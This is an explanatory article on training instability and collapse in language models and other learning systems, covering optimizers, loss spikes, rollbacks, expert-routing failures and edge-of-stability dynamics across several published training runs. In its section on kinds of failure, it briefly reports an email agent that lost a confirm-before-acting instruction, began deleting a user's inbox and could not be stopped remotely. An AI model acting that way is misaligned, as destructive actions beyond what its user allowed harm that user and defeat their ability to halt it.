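# Training instability and collapse in machine learning systems that learn from human data

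## What counts as a collapse, and how does human data reach a learning system?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developers want. This usually runs smoothly, but sometimes it breaks down. The error may rise sharply and stay high, the network may stop learning anything new, its answers may shrink to a single phrase, or a model that looked fine in testing may behave badly with users. People call all of these "collapse", which is part of what makes the subject difficult. The language models behind chatbots, which attract the most attention, learn largely from what people have written and how people have judged their answers, and a few keep learning from their users after release. People may therefore suspect that learning from human data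 itself makes these systems unstable.

### One training step

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one training step the network reads a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss measures how poor those predictions were. At a single position it is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{the token that really came next})$$

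so a probability of one half costs about 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. The loss of the step is the average over the batch. Batches can be enormous. For the largest of the six open models that the K2 Team (2026) document in *K2-Horizon*, a batch held about 33.5 million tokens, and pretraining ran for 450,000 steps.

The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Moving each weight a little way against its gradient lowers the loss on that batch. The learning rate, $\alpha$, controls how far the weights move. In the simplest version, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $g$ is the gradient.

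The gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, so too long a step lands somewhere that slope no longer describes. The learning rate controls the step length, and the K2 Team found that the best rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of active parameters. A model with a hundred times as many active parameters therefore needs a rate about ten times lower. The team started each pretraining run at one ten-thousandth of its peak rate, raised the rate over the first few thousand steps, and capped the overall size of the gradient throughout.

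Few large language models learn by the plain update. The usual choice is Adam, from Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014), or a close relative of it; the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most common methods of its type. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

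Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ respectively corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the default values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average reaches back over roughly the last ten steps and the second over roughly the last thousand.

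The division makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, so do the top and bottom of the fraction, and the step stays the same. A weight moves by about $\alpha$ per step if its gradient keeps its sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping, because the flips cancel in $m$. So $\alpha$ roughly limits the step size. Kingma and Ba work out an exception for a weight whose gradient has been zero at every step until now. Late in a run, the default settings then give a step of about 3.2 times $\alpha$, because the slow average of squares has barely risen. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value in *K2-Horizon*, the step in the same situation is less than half of $\alpha$.

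### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention lets each position draw on other positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector that came in, and a normalisation step keeps the vectors at a standard scale. The vectors between the layers are the model's representations, its internal encoding of the text. The number of layers is called the model's depth. The 2017 translation model has six layers in each half, and the largest K2-Horizon model has 61. Depth matters for training because the gradient has to travel back from the output through every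 layer.

Within attention, learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, once rescaled, is an attention logit, a raw score for how much the first position should draw on the second. The softmax function turns raw scores $z$ into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights then mix the values:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

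Vaswani and colleagues divided attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key, because they were concerned that large scores would make the softmax gradient too small. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With their $d_k$ of 64, a typical score is around 8 in size. Softmax uses exponentials, so a gap of 8 between two scores becomes a ratio of about 3,000 to one between their weights. Nearly all the weight then falls on one position, the gradient through the softmax almost vanishes, and learning there stalls. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to a typical size of about 1. The calculation assumes that the components have variance 1, but nothing in the formula keeps the learned queries and keys that small.

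The output layer multiplies the final vector by another matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which has 250,624 tokens in most of the K2-Horizon models. A second softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities, which are used to compute the loss. The 2017 design does not divide the output logits by anything.

### The stages of training, and where people come in

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. Pretraining, by far the longest stage, consists of next-token prediction on a vast body of text. Human data enters mainly through web text. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* lists "trillions of high-quality, human-created datapoints" among the reasons for the rise of chatbots, alongside better hardware and the transformer. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion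 tokens at this stage, then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected material.

Fine-tuning usually keeps the same objective but changes the training text. The model now learns from demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour the developers want and may be written by people or by other models.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or acts in an environment and receives a score, called the reward. The update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The reward can also be produced without people. For its flagship model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models in sandboxes, search engines and conversations with simulated users, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome.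 Fine-tuning came last in that case, but the order varies between training recipes. Unlike in the other stages, the model generates its own training material, so a change in the model also changes what it learns from next.

Most models stop learning once the company releases them, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, keeps training its Tab model. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and the suggestions that users accept or reject become training data. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. Cursor also says its coding agent, Composer, receives feedback from users within an hour. This is live human data, since people react to what the model has just done. Conversations with a chatbot can also be live human data if the operator trains on them. Cursor called its approach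 unusual and wrote that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labelers.

As people publish what language models write, machine text dilutes the human text on the web, and later models train on the mixture. Scientific American compares text that AI has not touched to prewar steel, which makers of Geiger counters value because it is free of contamination. Developers also add machine text deliberately. The pipelines in *K2-Horizon* produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, while the full corpus for four of the six models came to 22 trillion. Human data is therefore only part of what a current model trains on, and sometimes not a large majority.

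### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-ended" comes largely from research on artificial life. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, take evolution as the model case because it is a single process that has kept producing new things for billions of years, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm stops once it finds a solution. They write that even the most sophisticated evolutionary programs soon run out of new things to find. In this ordinary sense, an open-ended system has no fixed task or end point and keeps producing or learning new things. Systems can be more or less open-ended.

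Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the idea precise by bringing in an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be texts, designs or game strategies. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

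$$\text{novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The definition has two conditions. The first is novelty, which means there is always a later output that is harder to predict. The second is learnability, which means studying more of the past always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static is not novel, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise there is nothing left to learn. A television that someone keeps switching between unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets both conditions, but only within Go. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated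 3D world, meets them for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off. Language models trained on a fixed dataset do not meet them for any observer who can model that dataset.

If a system's output narrows to repetition, it is no longer novel, so by the definition of Hughes and colleagues the system is no longer open-ended. Some collapses of open-ended systems would therefore be impossible by definition. The ordinary sense of "open-ended" avoids this problem and covers more real systems. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the formal definition but concede that fully open-ended systems are "not yet widely deployed", and place language models with memory somewhere on a continuum between static and open-ended.

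Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the formal definition because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum information an agent needs about its environment to earn a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A choice among 1,024 slot machines is not open-ended, because ten bits are enough to identify the best one. An infinite row of switches is open-ended if each has its own hidden payoff and about one in six is worth turning on. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, fails there because it samples a guess for every payoff and then selects the best combination, and with infinitely many switches no best combination exists. A learner can therefore fail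 in an open-ended environment for reasons unrelated to human data.

### Five failures with one name

The most literal kind of collapse is divergence, in which the loss starts rising in a run that had looked healthy and never comes back down. If the loss does come back down, the event is only a loss spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies a particularly costly form that appears only after prolonged training, and calls it a time-bomb spike.

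A network can also lose the ability to learn without any sudden failure. For example, a spam filter updated daily for years might still catch old tricks but learn new ones more slowly than the same network would if it started from scratch. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity".

Entropy collapse is the narrowing of a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For example, a model asked for ten bakery names might give the same name ten times. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. When it nears zero, the model no longer tries alternatives, so the reward can't favor one output over another. The K2 Team saw this in their smallest model when they trained it on mathematics alone, and switched to alternating mathematics with coding.

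Degradation over successive generations of models, usually called model collapse, can occur even when every training run goes well. In Live Science's *AI models trained on 'synthetic data' could break down*, Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist who studied the effect, compared it to scanning a photograph, printing it, scanning the print, and repeating the process. Each pass adds new errors to those from earlier passes.

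The last failure, behavioural breakdown, occurs in a model that still works. Sheth and colleagues describe an email agent whose user had told it to confirm before acting. When the agent's context, its working memory, filled up, the software that condensed it dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox while the user tried and failed to stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues report no damage to the network.

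### The premise

The claim to be tested is that exposure to human data destabilises open-ended systems. The closest match in the research literature is probably a passing remark by Hughes and colleagues. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions with people, and some see the resulting shift in the data as a nuisance or even a threat of "model collapse". Hughes and colleagues take the opposite view, that a changing stream of data is part of how systems become more capable. Even the worry they reject is about changes in the data rather than their human origin.

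That distinction matters for every kind of failure. Human data usually comes with a changing mixture of topics, noisy ratings, or a reward that the model can learn to exploit, and any of these might cause a failure regardless of who or what produced the data. Model collapse even seems to contradict the idea that human data is the cause, since the usual concern there is that human text is running short. A system's failure while learning from people is therefore only weak evidence that human data caused it. The evidence would be much stronger if the same system, with the same settings, failed on human data but remained stable on machine-made data that was equally varied and changed just as fast.

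## How often do large training runs fail?

Loss spikes are common in large pretraining runs. Developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that if the loss jumps, they can return to an earlier one and discard the training since then. This is called a rollback. Two of the six K2-Horizon models needed 40 or more rollbacks and still finished training. Nobody knows how many large runs fail outright, because developers rarely describe the ones they give up on.

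Rollbacks date to at least PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that PaLM's developers dealt with loss spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. The paper still treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

### The K2-Horizon runs

*K2-Horizon* contains the most detailed recent record. The K2 Team published the training logs of all six models and counted spikes both in the training that produced the final models and in the stretches it discarded.

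Counting spikes requires a definition that still works as the loss falls and its noise changes. The team took the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, $m_t$, and the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median, $\text{MAD}_t$. The score of a step with loss $y_t$ is

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\;\text{MAD}_t}$$

A few extreme values barely change a median, so one spike does not hide the next. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped. A spike episode starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

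This test is sensitive. In one episode, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which scored about 15, and training continued unaffected. A rise of about 0.06 would have counted as a spike at that point in the run. Other episodes were much worse. In one that began at step 84,114, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and had not come back down when that attempt ended. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same steps without trouble.

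The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and counted a rollback only if the run went back further than that. In the table, "kept" episodes occurred on the path to the final model, and "discarded" episodes occurred in training that the team threw away. 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The first has about 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them per token.

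| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
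| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 4.6 |

The team rolled back the flagship 40 times in 450,000 steps, or about once every 11,000 steps, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. The longest undid 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training. In phase 1, 69% of the episodes happened on stretches that the team later discarded, so they don't appear in the final model's loss curve.

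The count of 184 discarded episodes overstates the number of separate problems, because if the run resumed from a checkpoint and spiked again, the new spike counted as another episode. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. The counts also depend on when a team decides to step in. For the flagship, a program read the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten steps in a row had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. Engineers did deeper rollbacks by hand.

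Instability did not consistently increase with model size. The largest model had the most trouble per step, but the 7B model needed 43 rollbacks, the longest of which went back 22,124 steps, while the 32B model needed 13. The 36B-A4B model, a mixture of experts like the flagship, needed only five.

The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches of text at every step, but the 7B model had almost five times as many spike episodes, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. The 7B model's learning rate was twice as high, which may be part of the reason. However, the 3.7B model had an even higher learning rate and needed only one rollback.

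The flagship's two phases also offer weak evidence that human data is not the main source of instability. For phase 2, the team changed the data mixture and raised the share of web text, the main route by which human writing enters pretraining. The rate of rollbacks then fell by two thirds, whereas we would expect it to rise if human text were the main source of instability. Other differences between the phases could explain the fall. At the start of phase 2, the team also discarded the optimizer's running averages and raised the learning rate again from near zero, and the model had already trained on 7 trillion tokens.

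### Early and late spikes

*K2-V2* (2025) describes the same team's previous model, a 70-billion-parameter network. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of pretraining. Most of the K2-Horizon models kept spiking much later. The closest comparison is the 32B model, which had only 52% of its episodes in the first 40% of the run.

The K2 Team suspects the learning rate is the cause. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually over the run, while all but one of the six K2-Horizon models stayed at their peak rate until the end of pretraining. The exception was the 0.9B model, and 91% of its spikes came early. That fits the hypothesis, although the 0.9B model is also the smallest of the six and trained on less than a quarter as many tokens as the other dense models.

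In the flagship's next stage of training, called mid-training, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and stayed there. The team describes this stage as more stable than pretraining, and the spikes were milder. There were 12 in 57,000 steps, and ten of them barely crossed the threshold. But there were also three rollbacks, or about five per 100,000 steps, which is no better than phase 2 of pretraining. The rollbacks were shallower, at most 1,249 steps. Lower learning rates may therefore make spikes smaller without making rollbacks much rarer, but three rollbacks are too few to say much, and the data had also changed.

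### Which spikes matter?

Most spikes probably do little harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a biology model whose pretraining was continued on 304.4 billion tokens of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss spiked several times and recovered within a few steps without intervention. The developers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found essentially the same loss, which shows that the spikes left no lasting damage. They think the corpus was so mixed that occasional batches produced large gradients and set off the spikes, but the comparison can't confirm this.

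In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team found that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, so it rolled back training after wide spikes but let it continue through narrow ones. It is difficult to tell early enough which kind of spike a run has.

In 2025, Marin, an open lab that shares its training runs while they are in progress, trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion parameters. The loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model, and more often than in a trial run with 70 billion parameters. Marin's account from that year recalls that when the team posted the loss curve, some people thought the run was already doomed, while others the team trusted said it was probably fine. The team continued the run. The loss was recovering quickly after each spike, and the model was well ahead of the lab's earlier ones for the computing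 power used.

The Marin team also tried to make the spikes smaller. At around step 56,400 it lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, since normal gradients were about 0.2 and larger ones often came before a spike. At around step 72,200 it began to limit weight updates that were more than two standard deviations above the recent average. It also skipped some abnormal updates. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) sums up these and later attempts with "Nothing helped," but Marin's own retrospective says the measures softened the spikes without ever removing them. The team also accidentally switched off the update limit for several thousand steps, which may have made the instability worse.

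The Marin team then saw a small spike that it called the "Bad Spike". The loss did not return to its previous level afterwards, which puts the event somewhere between a loss spike and divergence. By step 80,000, after about 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer avoid the spikes.

It tried two ways of saving the run without changing the network. First it rebuilt the optimizer's stored history from the last good checkpoint. The gradients were steady for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned. Next it replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a newer optimizer called Muon. This looked promising until the loss started to climb.

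Finally the team added QK-norm, which rescales the queries and keys in attention so that the attention logits cannot grow without limit. The team kept the weights from step 80,000 and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first, then recovered. Marin's first account says this took about 6.5 billion tokens, and the Marin retrospective says about 10 billion. Both figures are a very small fraction of the training already done. The spikes disappeared, and the model trained for another 80,000 steps before the team moved on to the final stage.

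This was a rescue rather than a controlled experiment, but the two failed attempts from the same checkpoint are fairly convincing evidence that QK-norm helped. After this change to the network, the spikes stopped and the run finished the same main dataset, so there was no need to remove the human text.

QK-norm may not have been the only fix. Marin notes that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without it, and suggests that better-tuned settings might have been enough. Marin's peak learning rate was nearly five times that of the K2-Horizon 32B model. This is only weak evidence that a lower rate would have worked, because the two runs also differed in other ways, including batch size.

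Marin had another apparent problem near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted and stayed at its new level. This time the loss on held-out data did not change, which suggested that the training text had changed and the network was fine. The cause was a simple shuffling method that could leave related documents close together. The team went back to step 160,000 with a better shuffle and a cleaner selection of mathematical text, and the shift did not return. A lasting shift in the training loss can therefore look like a failure when the model has only reached a different part of its data.

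### Runs that report no spikes, and one that reports many

Some developers report smooth runs. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that all three of their models "completed training with zero loss spikes." The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them per token, and trained on 17 trillion tokens.

The word "completed" matters, because the first few attempts at Trinity Large failed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. The team tracked the balance between experts with a measure called MaxVio:

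$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{load of the busiest expert} - \text{average load}}{\text{average load}}$$

A MaxVio of 0 means that every expert gets the same number of tokens, and a MaxVio of 3 means that the busiest expert gets four times the average. In the failed runs, the balance looked fine at first. Then MaxVio rose suddenly, some experts collapsed, the loss stopped falling, and benchmark scores stopped improving. This can happen without a loss spike, so counting spikes, as the K2 Team did, could have missed these failures.

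Lowering the learning rate helped for a while, as did two smaller changes, but the same failure kept coming back. Sirovatka and colleagues were short of time, so they made six changes at once. Among other things, they introduced a new method of balancing the experts, used higher numerical precision, and stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same training sequence. The next run was stable, but nobody can say which change fixed it.

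Even that run needed a change partway through training. The team had planned to use z-loss, a penalty that discourages large output logits, but a bug had left it switched off. When the largest logits kept growing, the team turned the penalty on at a hundredth of the planned strength, because higher values destabilised the network.

Sirovatka and colleagues used QK-norm in Trinity Large from the start, partly because earlier work, including work on the Kimi models, had found that attention logits were more likely to grow too large with their optimizer, Muon, than with AdamW. Adding this protection later can be a lot of trouble, as it was in Marin's run.

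DeepSeek had more trouble training the largest version of V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) acknowledges "notable instability challenges." Rollbacks restored the run temporarily, but the spikes recurred. The developers found that the spikes consistently coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make those values more likely.

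DeepSeek clamped certain values in the expert layers, most of them to a range from −10 to 10. It also used a method called Anticipatory Routing, which uses an older copy of the weights to choose the experts and the current weights for the rest of the computation. This breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the network. Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek used it only when a spike occurred. The training software then rolled back a short distance, turned on Anticipatory Routing for a while, and returned to normal training.

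DeepSeek says that both methods work but still lack a full theoretical explanation. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the number of spikes or rollbacks in its discussion of instability, so there is no way to tell whether the run was more or less stable than the K2-Horizon flagship. The software handled rollbacks automatically, so there may have been many or few.

### What goes unrecorded

Some problems also don't show up in the loss curve. *K2-Horizon* reports that partway through mid-training, its 3.7B model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike at the time, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, so less frequent testing could have missed the drop.

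A larger gap in the record is that the companies with the most powerful models publish little about how they train them. *K2-V2* describes the development of such models as increasingly a "black box". The detailed accounts come mostly from developers committed to openness, who may not be typical. They may have less computing power for trial runs, which would make failures more likely, but a lab that plans to release its logs also has a good reason to be careful.

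Even open developers write mainly about models they finished. The failed attempts at Trinity Large are known because a later attempt succeeded and led to a technical report. If the team had run out of time, it might not have published one. But a dramatic rescue is more likely to get its own article than a run that went smoothly. These biases have opposite effects on the apparent failure rate, and without a list of all the large runs that developers started, nobody can tell which bias is stronger or calculate the true rate.

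## What makes the loss blow up?

Developers of large models often stopped loss spikes without finding out what had caused them. Researchers have identified several mechanisms that make the loss blow up, mostly by studying small models, where they can trigger failures with little compute by setting the learning rate too high. Each mechanism has its own remedy, which may not work for the others.

### Steps too long for the curvature

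The simplest failure needs only one weight. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $w=0$. The number $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the parabola bends, and the gradient is $\lambda w$. Work on curvature usually writes the learning rate as $\eta$ rather than $\alpha$, so one step of plain gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

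Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it than before. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, the weight lands farther away on the other side, where the gradient is larger, so the next step is longer. With $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.21$, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the distance is about 117 times as large. With $\eta=0.19$, the factor is $-0.9$, and after 50 steps the distance shrinks to about half a percent of its starting value.

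The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and one unstable direction is enough to make it blow up. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate to $2/20 = 0.1$. Gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges in the steep direction while still converging in the shallow one.

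The obvious remedy is a lower learning rate. Another is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a cap. In the one-weight example with $\eta=0.21$, a cap of 1 stops the explosion, but the weight bounces indefinitely between about $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The cap limits the length of each step, but the learning rate is still too high for the curvature.

### Why networks can survive above the limit

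A parabola bends equally everywhere, so a rate above the limit always ends in divergence. A network's curvature changes as its weights move, and this can save the run. Two weights are enough to show how. Let the network multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and train it to return the input unchanged. The loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Write $r = w_1w_2-1$ for the error. When the error is small, the sharpness is close to $\lambda = w_1^2+w_2^2$. Working out one step of gradient descent gives

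$$r \leftarrow r\,\big(1-\eta\lambda+\eta^2 r(1+r)\big) \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - 4\eta r + \eta r^2(\eta\lambda-4)$$

While the error is tiny, the first formula is almost the same as the parabola's, so the error flips sign and grows at each step if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2. In the second formula, these flips make the term $-4\eta r$ partly cancel from one step to the next. The last term is negative if $\eta\lambda$ is below 4, and its size grows with the square of the error, so a big enough error lowers the curvature.

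With a learning rate of 0.2, the limit on the curvature is 10. The starting weights are $w_1=3.5$ and $w_2=0.3$, which give a curvature of 12.3. Training then goes as follows.

| Step | Error $r$ | Loss | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 12.4 |
| 11 | −1.97 | 1.94 | 9.4 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | about 0.001 | almost 0 | 6.9 |

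The loss rises more than a thousandfold and then falls almost to zero, because the weights have moved to a flatter region where the same learning rate is safe. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls this the catapult effect. It finds a "lazy" phase at low rates, where the curvature hardly changes, a catapult phase above the parabola's limit, and a divergent phase at still higher rates. For networks built from the common ReLU component, it conjectures that training can avoid diverging at rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting curvature, which is six times the parabola's limit. The climb can also be short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of units in a layer, according to the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

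The catapult applies to a run that starts above the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that networks also drift up to the limit from below. They trained a small network on 5,000 photographs and used all of them at every step, so random sampling could not affect the result. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. But the run didn't diverge; the loss kept falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

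They also cut the learning rate partway through training, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. Lowering the learning rate may therefore be a less lasting fix than it would be on a parabola. A low enough rate does keep the sharpness below the limit for the whole run, but in one of their comparisons training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

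*Self-Stabilization* (2022) reports that, for most of training, steps that lower the loss also raise the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues did not know why. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that the sharpness rises only if it would settle at a higher value than it started from and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

These results only partly carry over to language models. Language models train on a different random batch at every step, and Cohen and colleagues note that the sharpness then does not level off at any particular value. Crossing the limit is also a poor warning sign. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$ in a small transformer that was at the edge of stability and still training. The curvature along the optimizer's step was equal to $2/\eta$.

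The edge of stability helps explain why developers start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, a practice called warm-up. Each small overshoot flattens the loss a little, which prepares the network for a higher rate. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that longer warm-up made their models less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. Without the longer warm-up, their larger models were unstable at a peak rate of 0.3.

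### Adam's slow second average

Dividing by $\sqrt v$ protects Adam against large gradients only if $v$, its running average of squared gradients, keeps up with them. Suppose a gradient has long been steady at 1, then rises to 10 and stays there for 20 steps. With $\beta_1=0.9$, Adam's running average of the gradient reaches 8.9. With $\beta_2=0.999$, $\sqrt v$ reaches only 1.7, so the update is about 5.2 times its usual size. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $\sqrt v$ reaches 8.0, so the update is only about 1.1 times as large as usual.

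*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) found that gradients in a model's early layers, and Adam's running averages of their squares, could shrink almost to zero and then jump when a large gradient arrived.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lag can cause a spike even without a sudden large gradient. Its simplest test uses a single weight with the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. Plain gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked even at 0.001.

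The reason is that Adam's effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt v$, which rises as $v$ falls. Because Adam averages its gradients, the limit on the effective rate times the curvature is higher than 2:

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt v} < \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1} = 38 \quad\text{for } \beta_1=0.9$$

As the weight nears the minimum, its gradient becomes tiny and $v$ shrinks by a factor of about $\beta_2$ per step. The effective rate rises until it crosses the limit, and the error starts to grow. At first the gradient is still too small to raise $v$, so $v$ keeps falling and the instability gets worse. Eventually the gradient becomes large enough to raise $v$, and the loss comes back down. In one run with $\beta_2=0.99$, the loss climbed from step 782 to step 845. With $\beta_2=0.9$, $v$ responded sooner, and the loss rose only slightly before settling into small oscillations. The loss here,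 $\tfrac12\theta^2$, involves no data, so Adam can produce spikes without any contribution from the training text.

In a model with many weights, the loss may not rise when one direction becomes unstable, because the gradient may point mostly in other directions. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's division. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on artificial sequences, this curvature sometimes crossed the limit briefly without any effect. All seven spikes in the run came when it stayed above the limit for at least three steps.

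There is also evidence from a model of more realistic size. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on web text with well-tuned settings, then deliberately caused spikes by raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999. A lower $\beta_2$ is therefore a sensible remedy, but not a complete one, because the largest K2-Horizon model kept spiking at 0.95.

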